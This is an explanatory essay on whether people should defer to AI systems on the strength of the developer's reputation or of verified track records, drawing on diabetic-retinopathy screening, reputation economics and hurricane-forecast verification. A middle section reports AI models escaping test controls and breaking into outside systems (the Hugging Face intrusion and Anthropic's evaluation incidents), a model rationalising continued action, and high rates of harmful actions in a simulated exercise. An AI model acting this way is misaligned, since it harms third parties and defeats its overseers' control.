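# Should deference to AI systems rest on the developer's reputation or on verified track records?

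## What it means to defer to an AI system, and what can justify it

Deference to an AI system means accepting its output, wholly or in part, because of its source rather than because one has checked it. Family doctors in the United States have been able to do this with one diagnosis since April 2018, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program called IDx-DR. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A doctor uploads photographs of the patient's retinas to a server. If the pictures are good enough, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the program either reports more than mild retinopathy and advises referral to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and advises screening again in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the pictures, so practices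 with no background in eye care can use the program, but the doctor who gets the result usually can't check it before acting on it.

She has the results of the 900-patient trial behind the authorisation. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the program caught 87.2% of patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). So about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease would get a negative result, and nothing on the screen identifies them. She also knows who makes the program and that a regulator approved it, and she may have heard the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics use it. Which of these facts, if any, should determine how far she accepts the result?

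### Deference, trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use "trust" for several things that psychologists distinguish. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Trustworthiness, as used here, is a property of the system, namely whether it is in fact accurate and safe enough to deserve acceptance. Trust is an attitude in the person. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues define it, following organisational psychology, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output.

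How much people say they trust an AI system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their judgements about as much in response to the AI's advice as to a human's. Someone short of time may also follow a system without trusting it much. Conversely, someone who trusts a system may still do the job by hand when the stakes are high, as Schlicker and colleagues point out.

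Deference is narrower than reliance. A clinic that runs IDx-DR overnight to sort its queue, then has a specialist read every photograph, relies on the program but doesn't defer to it on the diagnosis. A doctor who sends a patient home based on the program's result does defer to it, even if she dislikes the program. Deference also comes in degrees, since a negative result may lower a doctor's suspicion without removing it.

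Some philosophers hold that nobody can literally trust a machine, because trust requires something like good will from the one trusted. They may be right, but we can still ask whether to accept a thermometer's reading, and how cautiously, without assuming the thermometer has good will.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its standard form, for human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other can be justified in believing one over the other, when he has no opinion of his own in the field to help him decide. Goldman distinguishes being an expert, which takes many true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions with them, from being a reputational expert, which takes only a widespread belief, right or wrong, that one is an expert.

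The question also applies to AI systems. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, takes up the philosopher Rico Hauswald's name for this version, the "subject/2-AI" problem, in which a layperson must choose between competing AI systems in a field she doesn't know. Whether an AI is an expert or only an instrument is disputed, and Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that it could be both. Goldman's list of evidence is useful on either view.

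Goldman begins with the arguments that the experts give. Most of their premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot assess whether they are true. But the novice may notice that one expert keeps rebutting the other and is never rebutted herself. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of expertise and warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. In *Experts*, a later reply, Grundmann gives it no substantial weight, since a quack may debate as well as a real expert. The worry is worse with language models because their good and bad answers alike come with fluent explanations. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) observes that a novice might judge a model's medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician would ask whether it gets the urgency right and separates established treatment from contested treatment. IDx-DR returns only a result,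 so it gives the novice no argument to assess.

Next comes agreement from other experts, and here Goldman does some probability theory. Let H be the claim in dispute. Expert X's belief in H supports it to the extent of the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

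When Y blindly follows X, he is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so his opinion adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Suppose each of two AI models is four times as likely to give a particular diagnosis when it is correct as when it is not. Their agreement multiplies the odds of that diagnosis by 16 if their errors are independent, but only by 4 if one model simply repeats the other's answer.

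A user who consults several models can't assume that their answers are independent. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and human specialists appraised papers on microbes and cancer. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the specialists, and more than the specialists agreed among themselves. The models may have been right more often, but training on much the same text would produce the same pattern. If shared training is the cause, the user learns little more from asking three models than from asking one.

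Goldman's third kind of evidence is appraisal by people who are supposed to know, including formal credentials such as degrees and licences. The FDA's authorisation clearly fits this description, and most of what the public knows about a large AI model fits it more loosely. A model's rank on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, is like an examination grade, and the developer's name is like the university's name on a diploma. Goldman allows the competence of proven experts to count as evidence for the competence of people they have trained. Buyers reason in much the same way when they expect a firm's next model to be good because its last one was. A model's size is more like years of schooling, which contribute to competence but are not a sample of competent work. Developer reputation, then, is what people believe about a model based on its maker's name, its size and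 its standing on well-known benchmarks.

Credentials are evidence of expertise, but they can be out of date or fail to show which expert to trust. Grundmann notes that certificates and awards mostly reflect past expertise. Some award-winning scientists have gone on to hold crackpot theories. According to Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, both sides of lasting disputes have experts with excellent credentials.

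Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers often measure their own systems' performance, or help to. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three validation studies of another retina-reading program, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients, and some of them work for the company that makes it. That is a reason to want independent figures as well, though it doesn't make theirs wrong.

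That leaves past track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Goldman argues that a novice can check some of an expert's answers without knowing the field, because a statement that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can judge later. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outdoors there that day will be able to tell. If a person keeps predicting such things correctly, the novice can infer that she has some special knowledge without learning what it is. Similarly, an untrained owner can't say what will fix the air conditioner but can see that it is running again.

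Goldman concedes that novices seldom have access to experts' track records; a juror, for example, can't go and collect them on rival witnesses. Grundmann would limit the use of track records to fields that make predictions, and adds that many of those fields confirm their predictions in laboratories, where laypeople can't follow the process. Levy gives the example of new brake pads that work well, which are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads but poor evidence that the car needed them. He argues more generally that applying any of Goldman's criteria to a live dispute takes expertise that the novice lacks. Eye screening raises the same problem as the brake pads, because a patient who got a negative result and still sees well a year later may have had the disease all along.

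### Verified records and benchmark scores

A track record is a count of a system's past outputs on real cases and of how many proved right. Levy's objection shows that a count alone is not enough, because someone competent has to establish what the right answers were. A track record is verified when someone other than the developer has checked its cases, outcomes and counting rules.

The counting rules can change the result considerably. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on patients in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System, with three retinal specialists supplying the reference grades. The program's sensitivity for disease that warrants referral was 91% under one European grading standard and 68% under an international one. A developer free to choose between the standards could report the higher figure without falsifying anything.

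Verification doesn't remove the need for deference. A doctor who accepts an audited figure still defers to the auditor about the count, and Levy could fairly ask how she chose the auditor. But the count is of something definite, and the auditor has less to gain from it than the developer does.

The record must also be specific to a domain, meaning a kind of task narrow enough that accuracy on past cases helps predict accuracy on the next one. Domains can be narrower than they look. In the Hoorn study, the program's sensitivity for vision-threatening retinopathy, the more severe form of the disease, was only about 62–64%, so the 91% figure would have been a bad guide to it. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that users should withhold deference whenever a question falls outside the system's validated domain. The record also applies to only one version of the system, meaning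 one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and settings, so the Hoorn figures apply only to IDx-DR 2.0.

A track record covers whatever cases arise in use, whereas a benchmark tests a system on tasks chosen in advance, with fixed answers and under conditions that differ from those of use. The two are easily confused because both are reported as a percentage correct. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* recounts that in 2016 researchers at Google reported sensitivity above 96% and specificity above 93% for a retina-reading network on two validation sets. *From validation to public health impact*, which describes such early datasets as curated, cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. These figures are modestly lower, but because the systems differ, the comparison can't show that curated tests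 overstate performance.

The real-world percentages cover only gradable images. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) stress in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* that actual screening also involves missing and low-quality pictures. Neither percentage includes patients whose photographs the program can't read, though they still need to be screened.

The IDx-DR trial falls somewhere between a benchmark and a record of use. Its 900 cases were real patients at 10 primary-care sites, but it ended before the product went on sale. Tracking the program's accuracy after that would be hard, because programs of this type take the clinician out of the loop. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* says this comes "at the cost of any continual feedback signal". Specialists discover false alarms when they examine referred patients, but a patient whose disease is missed is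 sent home for 12 months without a specialist exam that could reveal the error.

### Who defers, and what they can observe

Users, meaning both clinicians and the hospitals or companies that deploy a system, see its output, its maker's reputation and a patchy sample of later outcomes. Schlicker and colleagues observe that one person may judge a system by her own experience and another by a certification label, and that each person's verdict can then become a cue for others. A label can therefore influence many people who never see the evidence behind it.

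Users may also have to defend what they did. *Augmentation or erosion?* relays a September 2026 article reporting the first negligence claims against England's National Health Service in which the use of AI is a possible factor. The article recommends that clinicians be able to give a reason for following a system's answer other than that the system produced it. Read strictly, this rules out deferring to an AI simply because it is an AI, but leaves open whether a good track record would count as another reason. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, greater average accuracy creates no legal duty to follow a machine; such a duty, if one arises at all, would require lawful approval, institutional endorsement, clinical applicability and meaningful interpretability. Approval and endorsement are credentials in Goldman's sense.

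Regulators can see data that no user sees. The FDA itself evaluated the 900-patient study. But a regulator deciding on an application mostly sees what the developer has submitted, before the product is in wide use.

An overseer is a person or AI system whose job is to accept, reject or correct another AI's work. AI judges, which are language models that grade or choose between outputs, can fill this role. An overseer may see thousands of outputs, sometimes with the working behind them, so it can catch inconsistencies that a single user would miss. But when it must decide, it usually lacks the ground truth (the correct answer or actual outcome), which would make deference unnecessary.

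*Evaluating expertise*, a forum post about judging human experts, lists three ways to do it: score their past predictions, examine how they reason, or defer to other experts' opinions of them. Positions on deference to AI divide along similar lines. One is that the developer's reputation is a sound enough basis for deference, at least until something better is available. Another is that deference should depend on a verified track record for the version in use and the kind of task at hand. A third is that people should check the work itself wherever they can and treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence among many.

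## The case for relying on the developer's reputation

A newly released model has no track record, because nobody outside the developer has used it on real cases. Anyone who insists on a verified record before deferring must avoid the model, or check all its answers, until it has one. But the developer has usually released earlier models that people have used for years, and built the new one with much the same staff and methods. Someone who relies on the developer's reputation can use that history from the first day.

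Developers reason this way about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists experience with prior models among the grounds for the firm's expectations of its current Claude models. Anthropic has also made a broader claim about models that may not exist yet, based on who will make them. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the firm's main arguments is that any model it trains in the near future under its current standard practices is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals", according to a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

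Inferring how a model will behave from its developer's reputation is reasonable when there is nothing better to go on, but models from the same developer can differ a great deal. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how three Claude models behaved in a simulated hacking exercise that had no solution within its rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a difference that a user could not have predicted from Anthropic's reputation alone.

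Defenders of reputation can add that skills tend to go together. Pupils who do well in one school subject usually do well in others, and employers hire on that basis. If AI models are similar, then a model's size and its standing on well-known benchmarks are evidence about how it will do on untested tasks. The strength of that evidence depends on the correlation between general ability and accuracy in the domain concerned. If the correlation across models is 0.7 and the relation is roughly a straight line, the best guess for a model two standard deviations above average in general ability is 1.4 standard deviations above average in the domain. That estimate is useful, but the uncertainty around it is still about 71% as wide as it would be with no information about the model.

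How closely benchmark scores correlate is an empirical question, but even from a perfect correlation a user could infer only which model is likely to be better. To decide whether to defer to a model, the user also needs an estimate of how good it is, since the best of ten models at reading contracts may still misread one contract in three.

### What a firm stands to lose

A known firm also has more to lose from errors than an unknown one, which gives it a motive to keep its quality up. Economists have worked out when that motive is strong enough to work.

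Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what keeps a seller honest when buyers can't judge quality before they buy and no court will enforce the seller's promise. They assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. In their model, a firm can in each period supply the high quality it promised, or supply the lowest quality at the high-quality price and keep the extra profit. If it cheats even one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none buys from it again.

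The threat of losing every customer keeps a firm honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the lost future profit is worth more than the single gain from cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm makes nothing on its future customers and so loses nothing when they leave. Klein and Leffler show that such a firm will always cheat. They compare the amount customers pay above cost to "protection money".

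Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reaches a similar result, and treats the premium as the firm's return on the money it spent building its name. An earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the formula. Let c(q) be the cost of making a product of quality q, c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality on the market, and r the interest rate per period. Then the price of quality q must be

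p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

For reputation to keep a firm honest, the profit in each period has to equal the interest on what the firm could save by cheating once. A legal minimum standard therefore helps reputation to work. Raising that minimum, q₀, leaves a firm less to gain from what Shapiro calls milking its reputation, so a smaller premium is enough. The FDA's authorisation of eye-screening programs is one such standard.

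A worked example makes the condition easier to see. A firm earns 10 a year from its good name, over and above what it would earn without one. It can gain 30, once, by cutting quality. An AI developer might do this by skipping some of its testing, or by quietly moving customers to a cheaper model under the same name. The firm values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, money two years away at 0.81, and so on. Its future earnings from the name are therefore worth

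10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

If cutting quality would permanently destroy the firm's reputation, the firm would lose 90 to gain 30, so it maintains quality. But if customers notice only one lapse in five, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 90 = 18, and the firm cuts quality. The firm breaks even when customers notice one lapse in three.

The 1980 paper has a general version of this step. If customers observe true quality only with some probability, the premium changes as if the interest rate were divided by that probability. A firm that values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's has an implied interest rate of about 11%. If customers notice one lapse in five, the firm behaves as if the rate were about 56%. Its reputation would then have to bring in 16.7 a year to keep it honest, whereas 3.3 would be enough if customers noticed every lapse.

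Delay also weakens the discipline. Suppose customers notice half of all lapses but hear of them four years late. The expected loss is then 45 × 0.9⁴, or about 29.5, which is slightly less than the firm gains by cutting quality, so it does. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes more generally that reputations can work only imperfectly because they reward high quality only after a lag.

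Impatience has the same effect. If the firm in the example valued next year's money at 0.7 of this year's, its reputation would be worth only 23.3 to it, and it would cut quality even if customers noticed every lapse. Competition to release the next model first might make a developer this impatient. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI trained its models more aggressively in a race with Anthropic, after warnings that this could end in a hacking incident. If the reporting is right, one of the industry's best-known developers chose the short-term gain.

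### Who notices the errors

The example shows that reputation gives a firm a reason to avoid errors only where someone notices them. Whether anyone notices varies by domain, even for the same model. If a model writes a program that crashes, the user finds out that afternoon. If it drafts a contract clause that won't hold up in court, the client may find out years later, or never. If an eye-screening program misses a patient's retinopathy, she goes home without knowing she has it. A developer could therefore deserve its good reputation among programmers but have little reason to earn one among eye patients, who will hear of the same reputation.

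A drop in quality is also hard to detect when a product sometimes errs through no fault of its maker. Suppose a cheaper version of IDx-DR missed 20% of patients with the disease instead of about 13%. A clinic that screened 50 patients with the disease would expect ten misses instead of six or seven, and would learn of few of them in either case. No single miss would show that the maker had cut quality, because the original product missed patients too. To detect the higher miss rate, someone would have to collect cases from many clinics, find out which patients had the disease, and count the misses.

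Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983) models customers who can't fully judge what they bought. Better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. This gives some support to relying on reputation, since nobody has to keep formal statistics. But the result requires bad quality to dissatisfy customers at least somewhat more often than good quality does, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear leaves satisfied. MacLeod's survey of the economics of contracts and reputation finds that the efficiency of repeat purchase as a safeguard depends heavily on the kind of good or service. Advice that the buyer can't check, even afterwards, looks like one of the worst cases for it.

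Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know who made what they bought. If they don't, the maker of a bad product loses little, because buyers blame the whole industry. Many people encounter an AI model through a deployer, such as a hospital or an insurer, that may not tell them whose model it is.

The theory favours large developers in two ways. Klein and Leffler note that when customers share information only with family and friends, those people are more likely to have bought from the same firm if it is large, so news of a lapse does it more harm. They also argue that money a firm can't recover, such as money spent on advertising or specialised equipment, works as collateral that the firm forfeits if customers leave. A developer that has spent heavily on training a large model needs customers to stay to earn the money back. By this reasoning, a model's size is weak evidence of its developer's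 good faith, though not of the model's accuracy.

The theory gives less support to the idea that a developer's reputation is a reason to trust its new models. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extends Klein and Leffler's model to firms with several products. He finds that a firm can carry its reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. Presumably a competitive firm earns just enough on each product to deter it from cheating on that product's quality, and has no extra profit to stake on another. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, so it is doubtful how much either can stake in this way. A developer's reputation may still be evidence of its skill at building good models, which is separate from its incentives.

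### What a name costs

Judging a developer by its name takes far less work than auditing its systems in every domain. A hundred domains and ten new versions a year would mean a thousand audits a year, many of which would need specialists to establish the right answers. Even searching for one kind of event in files a firm already has can be a large task. To find security incidents in its own tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of its models at work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out, and found four incidents.

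For many uses, the developer's reputation is enough reason to rely on an AI system. An audit of how well a model suggests recipes, for example, would cost more than it is worth, so it is sensible for users to rely on the developer's reputation instead.

Still, consulting a reputation takes little effort only because other people have already used the firm's products, noticed what went wrong and told others. Customers also pay for the discipline that reputation imposes on the firm, through a premium that has to be five times as large when they notice one lapse in five as when they notice them all. Anyone considering an audit should therefore weigh its cost against the premium it would save as well as the errors it would prevent. Shapiro points out that better information lowers the value of a good reputation to the firm that has one, so established developers may be less eager than their customers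 to see independent counts. New firms should want them more, because in Shapiro's model an entrant must sell at the price of the lowest quality until it has proved itself.

### Accuracy, candour and safety

A developer can have a reputation for accuracy (its models give right answers), candour (it tells the truth about them) or safety (it keeps them from doing harm), and it can deserve one without deserving the others. In 2026 two leading developers gave the public a good deal of evidence about their candour and safety, but almost none about their models' accuracy.

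According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security test, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI later admitted that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May that should have prompted an earlier response.

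Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. According to a correction in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models had not broken out of the test environment, which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left connected to the internet. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

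These disclosures are evidence of a safety failure, since both firms lost control of their own tests, but also of candour. In the worked example, a firm whose customers notice one lapse in five faces an expected loss of 18 if it keeps quiet and a certain loss of 90 if it tells them. A firm with only the motives that Klein and Leffler assume would therefore have said nothing about intrusions that the victims had missed. Anthropic may have expected the facts to come out anyway. Otherwise it must value candour, either for its own sake or because it thinks customers and regulators will reward it. OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and might have traced it to OpenAI.

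Neither firm was quick to look for incidents. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January, but it began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that the party that caused the harm may hold the record of what an AI agent did, and may not examine it until something external prompts it to.

A doctor or lawyer can learn very little from these tests about whether to accept a model's answer, because the tests concerned hacking and the models ran without the safeguards that the firms put on their public products. One finding that might carry over is Anthropic's conclusion that its models had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on with the task. A doctor would not want such bias in a diagnosis, but measuring how often it leads to a wrong one requires checking the model's actual diagnoses.

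Defenders of reputation reasonably reply that most published accuracy figures come from developers, so whether to believe them depends on what sort of firm is reporting. A firm that admits to intrusions nobody had noticed is less likely to be hiding bad results in medicine. Anthropic's later conduct supports this, because it voluntarily published a less flattering account of itself, which few firms do. In July it had described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, on the grounds that Claude believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

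The reply shows that candour makes a firm's figures more believable, but sincere figures can still be wrong, as some were in this episode. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, as Infosecurity Magazine also reported. The research groups METR and Redwood Research independently investigated OpenAI's case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 of the firm's AI agents had taken part in the attack, while earlier accounts had put the number at one or two.

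The investigators could not count anything until OpenAI gave them access, and a reputation for candour seems most useful at this stage. METR said the access set an excellent precedent, but it had limits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked the outside groups to look only at July 7 to 13, and that its own report left out the instructions its staff had given the agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the European Union's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both firms formal requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that as of December 6 the European Commission was still assessing the replies while it prepared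 formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Both firms have since promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish their findings with limited redactions. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, welcomes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. But he notes that in many cases AI companies have paid the same evaluators for testing work, and he wants the companies' money to pass through an independent grant-maker. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees can benefit from writing a favorable report, and can expect to damage its own reputation only if someone notices the bias.

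## The case for relying on verified track records, and how hurricane forecasting does it

Someone who accepts an AI system's answer because of the developer's reputation has to infer how the system will do on this case from the firm's earlier models, the system's general ability or the firm's fear of losing customers. A track record provides the most direct evidence, which is how often the system has been right on such cases before.

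A track record also gives the user a number to act on. Suppose a system has been wrong in 5% of cases, and the colleague she would otherwise ask has been wrong in 10%. If the question has only two possible answers and their errors are independent, the system is right about 68% of the time when the two disagree. She can work this out without knowing who made the system or how it works, but she needs reason to think that the next case resembles the past ones and that the record includes every error.

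The US National Hurricane Center tracks its own forecast errors and lists them individually in a public database that goes back to 1970. In 2025 its forecasters began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, and the center scored that model by the same rules as everything else.

### How the center scores a forecast

While a storm is active, the National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours that predicts the storm's position and maximum sustained wind at eight points between 12 and 120 hours ahead. When the season ends, the center scores these official forecasts and those of the computer models its forecasters consult. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules and the results for 2025.

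A forecast counts only if the center's final analysis classifies the storm as a tropical cyclone (the general term for hurricanes, tropical storms and weaker depressions) both when the forecast begins and at the time being forecast. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. At 12 hours, 215 counted, but at five days only 64 did, because a forecast made late in a storm's life has no storm to be compared with five days later. This rule prevents anyone from dropping a forecast because it is embarrassing, but it also leaves out one kind of mistake. If a model predicts a hurricane on day five and the storm falls apart on day three, the day-five forecast never enters the average.

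The National Hurricane Center issues a special advisory with a new forecast when a storm changes unexpectedly or a coast needs a warning before the next regular forecast is due. Although the public should use the new forecast, the center scores the original one. Until 2005, according to the center's procedures page, special forecasts overwrote the originals in its database. That probably made the center's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because forecasters wrote the replacements with hours of extra data, after events had made the originals outdated.

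To score a forecast, the center also has to decide where the storm went. After each storm, the center's analysts review all the available data and settle on a "best track", which gives the storm's position and maximum wind every six hours. The track error is the distance over the earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position. The intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

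The best track is partly a matter of judgement. Analysts smooth out short wobbles, so it may run five or ten miles from where a well-observed eye was at a given hour. That difference hardly matters when the average five-day error is 162 nautical miles. Uncertainty about what happened matters more for forecasts of a storm's size, meaning how far its strong winds extend on each side. Cangialosi and colleagues say the data are often insufficient to verify these forecasts comprehensively, and they give only some baseline statistics. The record for size forecasts is therefore weaker than the record for track forecasts, even though the same office scores the same storms.

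When the center compares models, it uses only forecasts that all of them made. The eastern Pacific results for 2025 show why. DeepMind's model was not available for the first five storms there. The official five-day forecasts had an average error of 100.2 nautical miles over all 67 cases, but 111.9 over the 49 cases for which the compared models were available. DeepMind's error on those 49 was 87.3. Comparing 87.3 with 100.2 would give DeepMind a lead of 13 miles, when on the same forecasts it led by nearly 25. With a different set of missing storms, the same mistake could have overstated DeepMind's lead.

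The center also scores models on the output its forecasters could have used. The main American weather model finishes its noon run about an hour after the center has released the forecast that starts from noon. So the center takes the previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength, and scores that instead of the late run.

### Allowing for easy storms

Average errors depend on the storms as well as on the forecaster. A season of storms that travel in straight lines will make anyone look good. The center therefore reports skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

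skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline for track forecasts is a statistical model called CLIPER5, short for climatology and persistence. It predicts where a storm will go from its recent motion, position, strength and the date, based on how earlier storms behaved. It uses no information about the current state of the atmosphere, so the National Hurricane Center treats its errors as the level expected of a forecaster with no skill. A perfect forecast scores 100, one no better than CLIPER5 scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

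The official three-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 had an average error of 85.2 nautical miles, and CLIPER5's error for the same cases was 293.6. Their skill was therefore

100 × (293.6 − 85.2) / 293.6 = 71.0%.

The correction can reverse how a season's forecasts are judged. The center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed were off by an average of 20.4 knots in 2025, compared with 13.6 over the previous five years, so the raw error was 50% higher. But the season had three hurricanes of Category 5, the strongest class, and an unusually large share of cases of very rapid strengthening. The error of the baseline for wind speed, a model similar to CLIPER5, rose from 19.9 knots to 37.8, so skill increased from 31.7% to 46.0%.

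In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, most of the apparent improvement came from easier storms. The official 12-hour track error was 17% below its five-year average, but the error of the CLIPER5 baseline was also down, by 15%, so skill rose only from 41.4% to 42.6%.

CLIPER5 is only a rough measure of difficulty. Over 1990–2009, its errors explained 67% of the variance in the center's annual track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at five days. Some of the unexplained variance must come from forecasters improving over those 20 years, which a measure of difficulty shouldn't explain. Even so, a five-day skill score may partly reflect how hard the season was. Some critics have proposed using an average of several good models as the baseline instead. Cangialosi and colleagues defend CLIPER5 as suitable, if imperfect, for judging a whole season, but think it is less useful for judging forecasts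 of a single storm.

### What the center found about DeepMind's model

Google DeepMind trained its model on global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to its *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model doesn't solve the equations of physics that conventional weather models use. In 2025 it produced 50 possible forecasts at a time, and the center scored their average. The table gives Cangialosi and colleagues' Atlantic results for 2025, with errors in nautical miles and skill calculated with the formula above.

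| Hours ahead | Forecasts compared | Official error | DeepMind error | Official skill | DeepMind skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 50% | 52% |
| 24 | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 65% | 70% |
| 48 | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 74% | 78% |
| 72 | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 72% | 77% |
| 96 | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 70% | 70% |
| 120 | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 61% | 60% |

Cangialosi and colleagues say the model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. That is a fair description of its lead on the skill scale, which was two to five percentage points, though its errors in miles were up to 18% smaller. The two were about level at four days, and the official forecast was a little better at five. The comparison leaves out the first two storms of the season, which came before the model was available. The 59 five-day forecasts cover at most eleven named storms, and successive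 forecasts of one storm tend to be wrong in the same way, so they are weaker evidence than 59 independent forecasts would be.

In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was slightly more accurate at 12 and 24 hours, but DeepMind's error was 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five.

Anyone can use these tables to test the developer's own claim. Google DeepMind reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2025, its three-day track error was 66.5 nautical miles. The physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the best of the other individual models, had a two-day error of 65.2, so the claim was almost exactly right at that range. At five days, however, DeepMind's error of 173.1 was barely lower than the European model's 174.5, so it no longer had a one-day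 advantage.

The tables also show where the model's reputation exceeds its record. Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, wrote that DeepMind's model ended 2025 with the best forecasts of both track and strength. Norcross disclosed a small role in designing how Google presents the model to the public. The claim is reasonable for track but generous for strength, since the model's intensity error was smaller than the official forecast's at three of the eight lead times in the Atlantic and larger at all eight in the eastern Pacific.

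The center's reputation needs correcting too. In June 2026, the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* still said that official forecasts have smaller errors, on average, than any individual model. That may be true over many seasons, but in the center's own tables for 2025, DeepMind's track forecasts had smaller average errors than the official ones.

The European Centre's AI model is a more striking case. The Centre runs what is widely considered the world's leading physics-based weather model, so a forecaster relying on its reputation would have expected its AI model to be good. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AI model was excellent at predicting hurricanes' tracks in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting their intensity. Its training data made hurricanes look weaker than they are. In these results,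 track and intensity are separate domains, even though the same model predicts both for the same storm.

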